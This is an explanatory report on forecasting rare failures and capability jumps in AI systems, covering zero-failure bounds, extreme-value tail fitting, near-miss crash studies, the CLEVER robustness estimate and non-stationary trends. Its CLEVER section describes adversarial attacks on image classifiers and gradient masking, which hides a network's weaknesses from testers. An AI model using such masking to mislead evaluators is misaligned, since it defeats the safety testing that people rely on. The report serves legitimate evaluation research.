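# Forecasting rare failures and sudden capability jumps in AI systems from short, changing records

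## What is to be forecast, and what the records contain

Forecasting abrupt events in AI systems is a branch of applied statistics that deals with rare bad outputs from systems already in use and sudden rises in what new systems can do. Engineers build these systems by adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters until the system does well on examples, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour. Nobody can yet tell from the parameters what a system will do on every input, so forecasters work from records of past behaviour, such as test scores and incident counts. Their main tools are extreme-value theory, which hydrologists and insurers used on floods and large claims, and change-point detection, which factory inspectors used to notice when a machine had drifted. Both work best on a long record of a process that stays the same, which AI developers seldom have because they replace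 their systems every few months.

### Failures and jumps

In this report, a discontinuity is a change in behaviour that is large and fast compared with earlier variation. It can be a failure or a capability jump, and the two have different causes.

A failure is a single output or action with a specified bad property, such as working instructions for a poison gas or a crash that badly injures someone. The system may not have changed before it failed; it may have had the same small chance of failing on every use since its release, and been used enough times for a failure to occur. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the failure rate times the number of queries. At a rate of one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has one chance in a thousand of catching a failure, while a billion queries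 in use should produce about a thousand failures. The count also depends on how failure is defined. The same paper computes it for harmful outputs only, then adds outputs in which the model did not refuse, and then adds gibberish.

A jump is an abrupt change in the level of a capability measure, or in how fast it rises. It can happen within one training run, when a skill stays near chance for a long time and then improves over a short stretch of training, or between one model and the next. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best score rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.6. It was one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

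Running more queries on the current system therefore gives a better estimate of how often it fails, but does little to help forecast capability jumps. The next model may be trained with a different method, and the old results would then describe a process that is no longer in use.

### Three kinds of record

The largest records contain one model's scores on many inputs, but even these cover far fewer inputs than a model receives once deployed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that an evaluation set typically contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Testers can enlarge such a record by paying for more queries. For their experiments on misuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Testers can also make each entry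 more informative. A pass-or-fail result carries little information when nearly every query passes, so some methods replace it with a risk score, a continuous measure of how close an input brings the system to failure. One such score is the elicitation probability, the chance that a fixed query makes the model produce the behaviour in question.

Records of a deployed system over time, by contrast, combine enormous exposure with very few events. The driverless-taxi company Waymo publishes crash data for its fleet, which had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. (A later Waymo update puts the total above 270 million by the end of June.) The March data imply roughly 156 crashes with any reported injury, 66 in which an airbag opened, and three that caused serious injury or death. A forecaster interested in the worst class has only those three data points,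 and may want to use the milder, more frequent crashes to help estimate its rate. Waymo takes the severity of an injury from police reports that it has to request, and records it as unknown when a report does not arrive in time.

The shortest records list the results of successive models. In data of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI counts 23 releases that set a record within their class, 10 of them non-reasoning models and 13 reasoning models. Without the division into classes, only 18 releases from GPT-4 onwards set an overall record, about one every ten weeks. Each score is an estimate, and the 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, almost as wide as the jump the model is supposed to mark. More testing cannot lengthen this record, because a new entry requires somebody to build a better model.

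### The statistical terms

An invented example illustrates most of the vocabulary. A tester gives each of 1,000 queries a risk score between 0 and 1. Of these, 900 score below 0.01, 90 between 0.01 and 0.1, nine between 0.1 and 0.5, and one above 0.5.

That breakdown is the *distribution* of the scores in the sample, or how much of the total lies in each range. A *quantile* is the value below which a stated share of the observations falls. Here the 99% quantile is about 0.1, because ten queries in 1,000 score higher. Jones and colleagues write the same quantity as Q(n), the value that one query in n reaches or exceeds, so Q(100) is about 0.1 and Q(1,000) is about 0.5. The *survival function* S gives the share of observations above a given value, so S(0.1) is 1% and S(0.5) is 0.1%. The tail is the upper end of the distribution, where the largest and rarest values lie. A developer who expects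 a million uses would like to know Q(1,000,000), but a sample of 1,000 almost certainly contains no value that large.

Two results are *independent* when knowing one does not change the odds of the other, as with two throws of a die. Test results are often not independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* uses 9,000 outputs per model, but they come from only 90 prompts, an average of 100 outputs each, and a model that has failed once on a prompt is more likely to fail on it again. The paper therefore calculates its error bars by randomly resampling whole prompts rather than single outputs. Treating the outputs as 9,000 independent trials would overstate the precision of the results.

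A process is *stationary* when its probability law does not change over time. Throws of a die are stationary as long as the die stays the same. If someone files down a corner, earlier throws become a poor guide to later ones. Waymo notes that its operations have expanded over time. Unless the new streets are exactly as dangerous as the old ones, a crash rate averaged over all the miles does not give the rate for any particular month.

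A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions. If 100 coin tosses give 50 heads, a 95% interval for the chance of heads is about 40% to 60%. The 95% describes the procedure's success rate over many repetitions. Kalra and Paddock note in a footnote to *Driving to Safety*, their 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, that once the data are in, the interval either contains the true rate or does not.

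### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A developer who logs the share of unsafe answers from a chatbot each week may want to know how bad a week could get if nothing about the system or its users changes. She can estimate this with extreme-value theory, which fits the tail of the observed values and extends it to rarer ones. If she can choose the inputs herself, she can use methods that steer the sampling towards likely failures to estimate a very small probability directly.

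She may instead suspect that something has already changed, perhaps after a silent update. Then she cannot assume that a single law produced the whole record. Change-point detection tests that assumption against the hypothesis that the law switched at some moment.

Or she may ask whether a change is coming. Neither family of methods is designed to answer that. Fitting a tail assumes that the distribution stays the same, and a change-point alarm can detect a change only after it has happened, with some delay. To answer, she needs a precursor, a measurable sign that appears before the jump, and some reason to think that the sign and the jump go together. By early September 2024, five models had held the top score on Epoch AI's index, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None was a reasoning model, so a test for a change associated with reasoning models would have had nothing to detect. Events of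 a kind absent from the record are even harder to forecast, because she doesn't have a list of what to count.

### The simplest baseline

Before trying anything more elaborate, a forecaster can ask what a clean test proves by itself. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in m trials is then (1 − p)^m. A large p would make a clean run improbable, so the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the clean run has a chance of just 5%:

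(1 − p)^m = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a catastrophe, and credited it to the statistician Hanley. They advise it for more than 30 trials, but it is close even at 20, where it gives an upper limit of 15% and the exact limit is 14%. For published series in which no vascular injury led to the loss of a limb or a life, the rule gave upper limits ranging from four in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

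If an AI system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce three million failures. The true number may be zero, but the trials do not rule out three million. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the tester would need three billion trials without a failure.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests a system that uses language models to translate plain-language requirements into a formal engineering notation, revising each attempt until it conforms to the notation's rules. All 604 test cases ended without an error. The paper reports an upper bound of about 0.5% (3/604) on the failure rate and limits the bound to cases drawn from the mixture of models it tested.

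The rule also works for exposure measured in miles. Waymo recorded no serious-injury crashes in three of its five cities, so the bounds for those cities follow directly from the mileage. The last column gives Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | 95% upper bound, 3/m (crashes per million miles) | Human benchmark (crashes per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
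| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Los Angeles is the only city where the clean record is long enough to exclude the human rate by this rule. The evidence from all five cities together is much stronger, with about three such crashes compared with the benchmark's roughly 50. The mileage needed grows quickly for rarer events. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

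*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious 95% limits can backfire when used in a later decision, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". It recommends a Bayesian approach, which expresses what is already known about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the clean trials. This is sound advice when relevant knowledge exists, but without such knowledge the estimate can depend heavily on the choice of prior. After 1,000 clean trials, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 0.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice, gives 0.05%, which amounts to a difference of half a million expected failures over a billion uses.

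*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism grows when an analyst combines several bounds. If none of ten different failures occurs in the same 1,000 trials, adding their ten bounds of 0.3% gives a bound of 3% on the chance of any of them. Applying the rule directly to the event "any of the ten", which also never occurred, gives 0.3%.

All of this presumes that the uses resemble the trials. Suppose that a share w of the uses belongs to a kind that the trials left out. The clean run contains no information about those uses, and their failure rate could be anything up to 100%. The best available bound on the overall rate is then

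w + (1 − w) × 3/m.

With 1,000 clean trials and only 1% of uses untested, the bound is about 1.3%, or up to 13 million failures in a billion uses instead of three million. More trials of the old kind barely help, because the bound can never fall below w. Jones and colleagues call this problem distribution shift and separate it from the problem of scale. Their forecasting method addresses only scale and assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that data from a beta test can narrow the gap but cannot deal with shifts over time.

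*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, concedes that assumptions of this kind are "normally wrong" but defends the calculation on the grounds that a safety claim that fails even if nothing changes was too optimistic to begin with. This is a fair way to use the 3/m rule to reject a claim, but passing the test is weaker evidence for a system that keeps changing. Strictly, every use of a new model version is untested, so w is 1 and the bound is 100% unless the developer can give a reason, independent of the count, why the old trials still apply.

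## Extreme-value theory: extending a fitted tail beyond the data

The 3/m rule uses only the number of trials and the fact that none failed, so it gives the same bound whether nearly all of 1,000 queries came close to failing or all of them stayed far from it. Extreme-value theory uses how close the queries came to failing, by fitting a curve to the highest risk scores.

Reading a quantile directly from the sorted scores, instead of fitting a tail, works badly for rare values and gives no estimate beyond the largest score. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square of the probability density at that quantile, so the error grows as observations become sparser.

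### The two limit theorems

Take n independent observations from the same distribution and call the largest M. As n grows, M tends to grow too, so statisticians subtract one constant from it and divide by another, both depending on n, to keep it on a fixed scale. Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and Gnedenko in 1943 found what can happen to the rescaled maximum. If its distribution settles down to a limit, and the limit does not put all its weight on a single value, then the limit is a *generalized extreme value distribution*:

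P(M ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)} for ξ ≠ 0,

P(M ≤ x) = exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]} for ξ = 0.

Here μ is the location parameter, σ > 0 the scale and ξ the shape, and the formula holds wherever the square bracket is positive. Asai (2023), in *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions*, compares the result to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations tend to a bell curve whatever distribution they came from. To apply the formula, a hydrologist divides a river record into years, takes the highest level from each, and fits it to these *block maxima*.

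That procedure discards the second-worst flood of a bad year even if it was higher than the worst flood of a mild one. The other theorem, which Balkema and de Haan published in 1974 and Pickands in 1975, uses every observation above a threshold u. Provided that the maxima obey the first theorem, the excesses y = x − u follow a *generalized Pareto distribution* more and more closely as u rises towards the top of the range:

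P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) for ξ ≠ 0,

P(excess > y) = exp(−y/σ) for ξ = 0.

The shape ξ is the same in both theorems, while the scale σ depends on the threshold.

Both theorems assume that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and that a limit exists. The limit exists for the normal, exponential and uniform distributions and for most other continuous distributions in common use. It doesn't exist for a record of passes coded as 0 and failures coded as 1, because the maximum is 1 once the record contains a single failure, and no rescaling can turn that into a curve with a tail to extend.

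The sign of ξ determines how the fitted tail behaves beyond the data. When ξ is negative, no value can exceed u − σ/ξ, as with the uniform distribution, where ξ = −1. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and raising a threshold by σ divides the probability of exceeding it by about 2.7. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the probability of exceeding a very large value falls only as a power of that value. At ξ = 0.5, for example, doubling such a value makes exceeding it about four times less likely. The variance is infinite when ξ is at least 0.5, and the mean is infinite when ξ is at least 1. Older texts treat the three cases as separate distributions for the maximum, named reverse Weibull (negative ξ), Gumbel (zero) and Fréchet (positive).

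### Fitting a tail, step by step

Suppose a tester gives 1,000 queries a risk score with no upper limit and wants to know how high the scores will go in use. She first chooses a threshold and will fit the generalized Pareto formula to the scores above it. If the threshold is too low, the formula may not describe those scores well. Raising it makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer scores to fit. Asai mentions the top 5% of values as a typical choice.

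The normal distribution illustrates how large the bias from a low threshold can be. It has no maximum, and its limiting shape is ξ = 0. Yet a generalized Pareto curve matched to the mean and variance of all normal values above the top 5% point has ξ of about −0.13, however large the sample. That curve ends 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, although about one normal value in 11 million lies higher. Raising the threshold to the top 0.1% point brings the fitted ξ closer to the truth, at −0.07, but in a sample of 1,000 only one observation would lie above that threshold.

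There are automatic rules for choosing the threshold. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) train a neural network to hedge financial positions against rare, large losses, and need a new threshold at each round of training. They use a sequence of goodness-of-fit tests to find a threshold above which the generalized Pareto distribution fits acceptably. If every candidate fails, they estimate the risk directly from the sample instead.

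Our tester takes the top 5%, which gives her 50 exceedances. Say that their mean excess ȳ is 1.11 and their variance s² is 1.54. Pérez Mendoza and Godin fit the curve by the method of moments, which chooses the parameters that reproduce these two numbers:

ξ = (s² − ȳ²)/(2s²) = 0.1,

σ = ȳ(s² + ȳ²)/(2s²) = 1.

The more common method is maximum likelihood, which picks the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. Asai notes that it needs a numerical search, which sometimes fails to converge when there are few exceedances, and that the usual theory of its errors holds only for ξ above −0.5. Within that range, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k exceedances. If maximum likelihood gives our tester the same ξ of 0.1, the standard error is 1.1/√50, or about 0.16. A 95% interval then runs from −0.2 to 0.4, so she can't tell whether the tail is bounded, exponential or heavy.

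Next she checks the fit. She can plot the sorted excesses against the values the fitted curve predicts. She can also refit at several higher thresholds to see whether ξ stays roughly level, as it should once the threshold is high enough for the theorem's approximation to hold. Formal tests are of limited help because 50 points are seldom enough to reject a wrong curve. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that passing such a test does not prove that the excesses follow the generalized Pareto distribution exactly.

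Finally she computes a return level, the value that the scores should exceed once in N queries. If p is the share of queries above the threshold, setting the tail probability equal to 1/(Np) and solving for x gives

x = u + (σ/ξ)[(Np)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(Np) when ξ is zero. With p at 5%, an event that happens once in 20,000 queries is 1,000 times rarer than an exceedance, and one that happens once in a million is 50,000 times rarer. The table gives the excess over the threshold for both, in scale units, with σ held at 1. In the last column, the tester knows that a score 10 units above the threshold means a failure, and asks how many failures a million queries will produce.

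| Shape ξ | Excess reached once in 200 queries | Once in 20,000 | Once in 1,000,000 | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 10 | 20 | 49 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 37 | 187 | 890 |

All four shapes are compatible with the same 50 exceedances. Their estimates differ by a factor of about two within the range of the data and by a factor of about 40 at a probability of one in a million. The estimated number of failures ranges from zero to 890. It is zero when ξ = −0.2 because the tail then ends at five units and never reaches ten.

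The range of 3.7–37 for the one-in-20,000 excess is somewhat too wide because it was calculated with σ fixed. In a real fit, a larger ξ tends to come with a smaller σ, and allowing for that narrows the range to roughly 5–27. More data also narrow the range, but slowly. To reduce the standard error of ξ to 0.05, the tester would need about 480 exceedances, or nearly 10,000 queries at the same threshold, and the excess could still lie anywhere from 7 to 15.

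### Near misses as a record of crashes

Road engineers extrapolated this way well before AI developers took an interest. A single junction has so few crashes that several years of police reports may not show whether it is dangerous, but it has near misses every hour. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) traces the approach to a 2006 article by Songchitruksa and Tarko, who estimated crash risk from near misses without crash records.

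Songchitruksa and Tarko measured the *post-encroachment time*, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another, on a crossing path, arriving there. Smaller values are more dangerous, so they negated the times to put the most dangerous events in the upper tail, where zero or above means a collision. Their longer report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, describes recording eight hours of traffic at each of several junctions with traffic lights. Automatic video detection was too inaccurate, so they measured the times by hand, frame by frame. They then kept the largest few negated values from each 15-minute block, a variant of the block-maxima method that discards less data.

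One junction in the study shows how much the estimated crash rate depends on ξ. From 62 extremes, two per block, the simplest model gives μ = −4.67 seconds, σ = 1.21 seconds and ξ = −0.237, with a standard error of 0.061 for ξ. A negative ξ means that the tail ends at μ − σ/ξ, which here is 0.43 seconds past the collision boundary. With these values, the formula for block maxima gives one crash in about 35,000 quarter-hours, or roughly one a year if traffic were the same day and night. If ξ were one standard error lower and the other values stayed the same, the tail would end 0.6 seconds short of the boundary, making a crash impossible under the model. If ξ were one standard error higher, the estimate would rise to about one crash a week.

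Songchitruksa and Tarko were frank about this weakness. They found a "promising relationship" between their estimates and the police counts, but the variance of the estimates was large because eight hours was too short. In simulations they needed a few weeks of observation to get intervals as narrow as those from three years of crash records. They also advise against symmetric error bars for distant return levels, because the uncertainty stretches much further upwards than downwards. (They tried letting the parameters vary with traffic volume too, a complication for the next section.)

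Later tests again produced usable rankings but imprecise numbers. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) applied the block and threshold methods to 4,189 lane changes on 29 stretches of freeway, each observed for about three hours. Songchitruksa had preferred the block method in his dissertation, *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, because near misses come in clusters and so are not independent. On the freeway records, the threshold method gave more accurate and reliable estimates, which the study attributes partly to the records being short. The crash estimates still varied so much that the study recommends comparing roads by return levels instead. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* later reviewed the field and described the prediction error as relatively high.

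The method has since become standard. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to negated time-to-collision. Time-to-collision is the time left before two vehicles would hit each other on their current courses. The paper cites evidence that such models predict crash frequency better than regressions do. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews work that draws its near misses from self-driving cars' sensors on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

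None of this removes the assumption, stated in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. Drivers brake and swerve hardest in the last few tenths of a second before a collision, so the tail may change shape there.

### CLEVER and the dispute over masked gradients

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, applied the same theory to image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image with a change too small for a person to notice. A successful attack shows that a change of a certain size is enough, but a better attack might need less. Weng and colleagues wanted to estimate a size below which no attack can succeed, and called their estimate CLEVER.

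The argument starts from the classifier's margin g, which is the winning label's score minus a rival's. To flip the label, an attacker has to reduce the margin to zero. If the margin can fall by at most L for each unit of change in the image, the attacker must change the image by at least g/L. For example, with a margin of 6 and an L of 12, the change must be at least 0.5.

The difficulty is finding L, the steepest slope anywhere in a region around the image (the *local Lipschitz constant*). *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, for a common type of network, even approximating such constants is computationally hard. Weng and colleagues estimated L by measuring the slope at 1,024 random points near the image, keeping the largest, and repeating this 500 times. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, the case with negative ξ, to the 500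 maxima and took its upper end as L. This is a bolder extrapolation than a return level because it extends to the end of the tail.

The reverse Weibull distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly all the images, but the test was too lenient because Weng and colleagues ran it on the same maxima they had used to fit the curve. The comparison with real attacks is more informative. If CLEVER were a true lower bound, no attack could succeed with a change smaller than the CLEVER score. For two of the three large networks, an attack did so on at most 4% of images. For the third, Inception-v3, an attack did so on 15% to 25% of images, depending on which wrong label the attacker aimed for. Weng and colleagues note that most of these violations were small.

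Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. In it, a fragile network first rounds its inputs to a grid of fixed values. The output is constant between rounding thresholds, so the slope at a random point is zero. CLEVER would then rate the network as extremely robust, although a change large enough to cross a threshold can still fool it. CLEVER applies only to functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, narrow enough to make the chance of sampling one as small as he liked. A defence that hides the slopes from the tester in this way, without removing the weakness, is called *gradient masking*.

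Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for developers who can see inside their own network, and who therefore know about the rounding step and can compute the slopes as if it did nothing. The researchers tried this on 100 images with a large network and two kinds of masking. For the easiest wrong label, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with image compression, so neither mask made the network look more robust.

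The reply deals with a mask that the developer knows about, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. His remaining worry was that rounding errors inside a computer can also flatten slopes, and CLEVER gives no warning when they do. Later evidence supports both sides. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) finds the scores close to the true smallest change on networks small enough to compute it, but notes that they certify nothing. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER's slopes with those from a method that guarantees its bounds. CLEVER's estimates were about 1% too low on average. At one point in the training of one network, however, CLEVER put the slope at about 127, compared with less than 4 at all other points, and the guaranteed method confirmed that 127 was wrong. This error made the network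 look too fragile, which is the safer direction, but nobody could have identified it from CLEVER's output alone. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still includes CLEVER among the estimation methods it surveys.

### What to measure

CLEVER fails on the staircase because the slopes that the tester samples are unrelated to the slopes that matter. A fitted tail can only continue a pattern present in the exceedances. If one query in 100,000 triggers a different mechanism, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. The resulting curve will be smooth and may fit the sample well, but it will leave the mechanism out. The forecaster therefore needs a severity measure on which high scores and failures have the same cause.

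Songchitruksa and Tarko found that very short post-encroachment times at busy junctions did not always indicate serious danger. When a queue of slow cars backs up across a junction, vehicles pass through the same spot within moments of each other, but with much less danger than when a driver runs a red light. Counting these crossings inflates the estimated risk, while excluding them would make a congested junction look safe. They used the time each vehicle took to cross the spot as a proxy for its speed and experimented with filtering out the slowest crossings, but had no firm rule for choosing the cutoff. For automated driving, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that estimated collision probabilities depend heavily on the chosen measure of danger.

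The measure also has to be continuous and have meaningful distances. Waymo's crash classes are ordered by severity, but the theory cannot be applied to them directly because they don't specify how much worse an airbag crash is than a minor injury. Impact speed would be a better measure. The choice of scale still matters, because ξ depends on the scale as well as on the danger. For example, the logarithm of a Pareto-distributed quantity with ξ = 0.4 has an exponential tail, with ξ = 0. A score bounded between 0 and 1, such as a probability, cannot have a positive ξ.

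Road engineers also have the advantage that a post-encroachment time of zero is a collision by definition. Toxicity classifier scores for a chatbot's answers have no equivalent point. An answer rated 0.95 may be a crude joke, while correct instructions for making a nerve agent may be polite, so the tail of the toxicity scores would be a poor guide to the failure a tester fears. The elicitation probability is a better candidate because it measures the failure itself, and Jones and colleagues base their forecasts of language model failures on it.

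## Tails that change over time, and records too short to show it

A tail fitted to past data describes the future only as long as the underlying distribution stays the same. Hydrologists and climate scientists often work with distributions that change during the record, because cities pave over river basins and the climate warms. Many of their records cover 50 years or more, yet researchers still disagree about whether that is long enough to show how a tail is changing.

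### Letting the parameters move

The usual way to allow for change is to keep the generalized extreme value formula and let its parameters vary. The simplest version gives the location a straight-line trend,

μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t,

and keeps the scale σ and the shape ξ constant. *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) fits this version to yearly maximum water levels at American tide gauges, 66% of which show a significant upward trend. The forecaster can also replace time with a *covariate*, a measured quantity that she believes drives the extremes. Songchitruksa and Tarko did this with traffic volume at their junctions.

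In the threshold method, the rate λ at which observations cross the threshold u can change as well. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) treats the crossings as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a rate that may vary over time. If yearly maxima have a moving location and scale, the rate of crossings per year is

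λ(t) = {1 + ξ[u − μ(t)]/σ(t)}^(−1/ξ),

or exp{−[u − μ(t)]/σ(t)} when ξ is zero. In that second case, the Gumbel case, raising the location by one scale unit multiplies the rate of crossing any fixed level by about 2.7.

*Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) explains that a shift in location moves all return levels by the same amount, while the effect of a larger scale depends on how rare the event is. For Gumbel maxima, a scale 10% larger makes a 1-in-100 event about 1.5 times as likely and a 1-in-10,000 event about 2.3 times as likely. A forecaster whose model lets only the location change could therefore miss the change that matters most for the rarest events. At the coastal sites in *Evidence for increasing frequency of extreme coastal sea levels* (2020), the best-fitting model was never one in which only the location changed. At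 several sites, it was one in which both location and scale changed, but those sites had long records.

### What "once in 100 years" means when the odds change

If nothing changes, the 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and the average wait for it is 100 years. With a trend, the yearly chance changes, so a flood with a 1% chance this year may not have an average wait of 100 years. One remedy is to state which year a return level applies to. *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations* gives its levels for conditions in the year 2000, and *Changes over time in the 100-year return value of climate model variables* (2025) calculates a separate 100-year value for each year, so that readers can compare 2025 with 2125.

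Suppose that yearly maxima follow a Gumbel distribution. The level with a 1% chance this year lies 4.6 scale units above the location, because −ln(−ln 0.99) = 4.6. If the location then rises by one scale unit over 20 years, the same level is only 3.6 units above it, and its yearly chance becomes

1 − exp[−exp(−3.6)] ≈ 2.7%, or about 1 in 37.

The same level is a 100-year event by this year's odds. If the rise continues at that pace, it is a 37-year event by the odds 20 years from now, and about a 30-year event by the average wait from today until the first exceedance.

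Serinaldi (2015) argues in *Dismissing return periods!* that extending return periods to changing conditions adds new misconceptions to the old ones. He prefers the probability of at least one failure over the life of a structure. For a sea wall built to the level in the example and meant to last 20 years, that probability is 18% without the trend and 30% with it.

The calculation takes the trend as known. A forecaster who has only the 20 maxima recorded during the rise would have to estimate it. Gumbel maxima have a standard deviation of about 1.28σ. To get the standard error of a slope fitted by least squares, she divides this by the square root of the summed squared distances of the years from their midpoint, which for 20 years is √665, or about 25.8:

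1.28σ/25.8 ≈ 0.05σ per year.

The true slope is σ/20, or 0.05σ per year, which is about one standard error. A test at the usual 5% level would therefore miss the trend about five times in six, even though it almost triples the danger. Maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently but would still miss it about three times in four. If the trend kept its slope for 40 years, least squares would detect it about four times in five, but by then the 1-in-100 event would have become a 1-in-14 event.

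### Is stationarity dead?

*On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015) defends a claim that seven of its nine authors made in *Science* in 2008, that stationarity is dead because human-caused climate change affects the water cycle everywhere, even in basins where people have built nothing. Planners had long adjusted their calculations for dams and growing cities and could check those adjustments against other basins, but they have no other planet against which to check adjustments for climate change.

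Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, replied that models with parameters that change over time can leave planners no better off. They reworked three published examples from US rivers and added confidence intervals. When an analyst infers the form of a trend from the data, uncertainty about that form adds to the ordinary sampling error. The analyst must also assume that the trend will continue for the whole life of the structure being planned, which is hard to justify without a well-defined mechanism. Where the form of the trend is uncertain, they would keep the stationary model and widen its intervals to allow for persistence, the tendency of high years to follow high years, which can look like a trend.

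In the straight-line example, leaving out a real trend puts a forecast off by the slope times the distance in time from the middle of the record. Including the trend avoids that error but adds a random one, equal on average to the slope's *standard error* times the same distance. Including it therefore lowers the mean squared error only if the true slope is larger than its standard error. For the 20 maxima, the slope and its standard error are almost equal, and both approaches miss the following year's true location by about 0.6σ. *Predictive, finite-sample model choice for time series under stationarity and non-stationarity* (2016) argues more generally that a slightly wrong model can forecast better than the correct one if its estimates are steadier. It recommends choosing between models by their predictions on held-out data rather than by a hypothesis test.

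Ignoring a real trend can add more error, however, than fitting one that doesn't exist. Fitting a trend when there is none raises the typical error from 0.3σ to 0.6σ, while ignoring a trend twice as steep as the one in the example raises it from 0.6σ to 1.1σ. Milly and colleagues emphasise the danger of missing a real trend that is still hidden by noise, because the effects of warming grow over the decades for which engineers design.

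*Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) fitted a stationary model to 11 overlapping 30-year stretches of the tide-gauge record at Delfzijl in the Netherlands. The median estimate of the 100-year level ranged from 412 to 490 cm across the stretches, which the paper takes as a reason to let the parameters change over time. But the 90% intervals for individual stretches were 146 to 285 cm wide, so a difference of 78 cm could easily be noise rather than a real change. The paper's solution is to average several models, weighting each by how well the data support it.

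The largest test of forecasts, *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* (2017), used 1,250 American records of yearly flood peaks. It fitted each model to the first half of each record and compared the predictions with the second half. The stationary model did best overall, and extending a fitted trend into the second half rarely helped. Where people had physically altered the river basin during the first half, the best forecasts by a wide margin came from a method that used the trend to estimate the parameters at the end of the first half, then held them constant.

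Knowing a mechanism may not tell us how large its effect is, either. Lettenmaier, one of the seven who declared stationarity dead, later co-wrote a paper reporting that extreme rainfall has increased but that many studies find little or no evidence of larger floods (Sharma, Wasko and Lettenmaier, 2018).

By 2015 the two camps were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Milly and colleagues agreed that extra parameters make estimates more variable, and said they had proposed to find the trend by combining river records with climate theory, models and expert opinion, not from the records alone. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, accept parameters that change over time when the analyst has information about how a basin has changed, such as the growth of its urban area. The two sides still disagree about changes that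 theory predicts but nobody can measure well. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would keep a stationary model and allow for more uncertainty. Milly and colleagues answer that if the future needs wider intervals than the past, the distribution has changed and the model is no longer stationary.

### The heatwave above the upper limit

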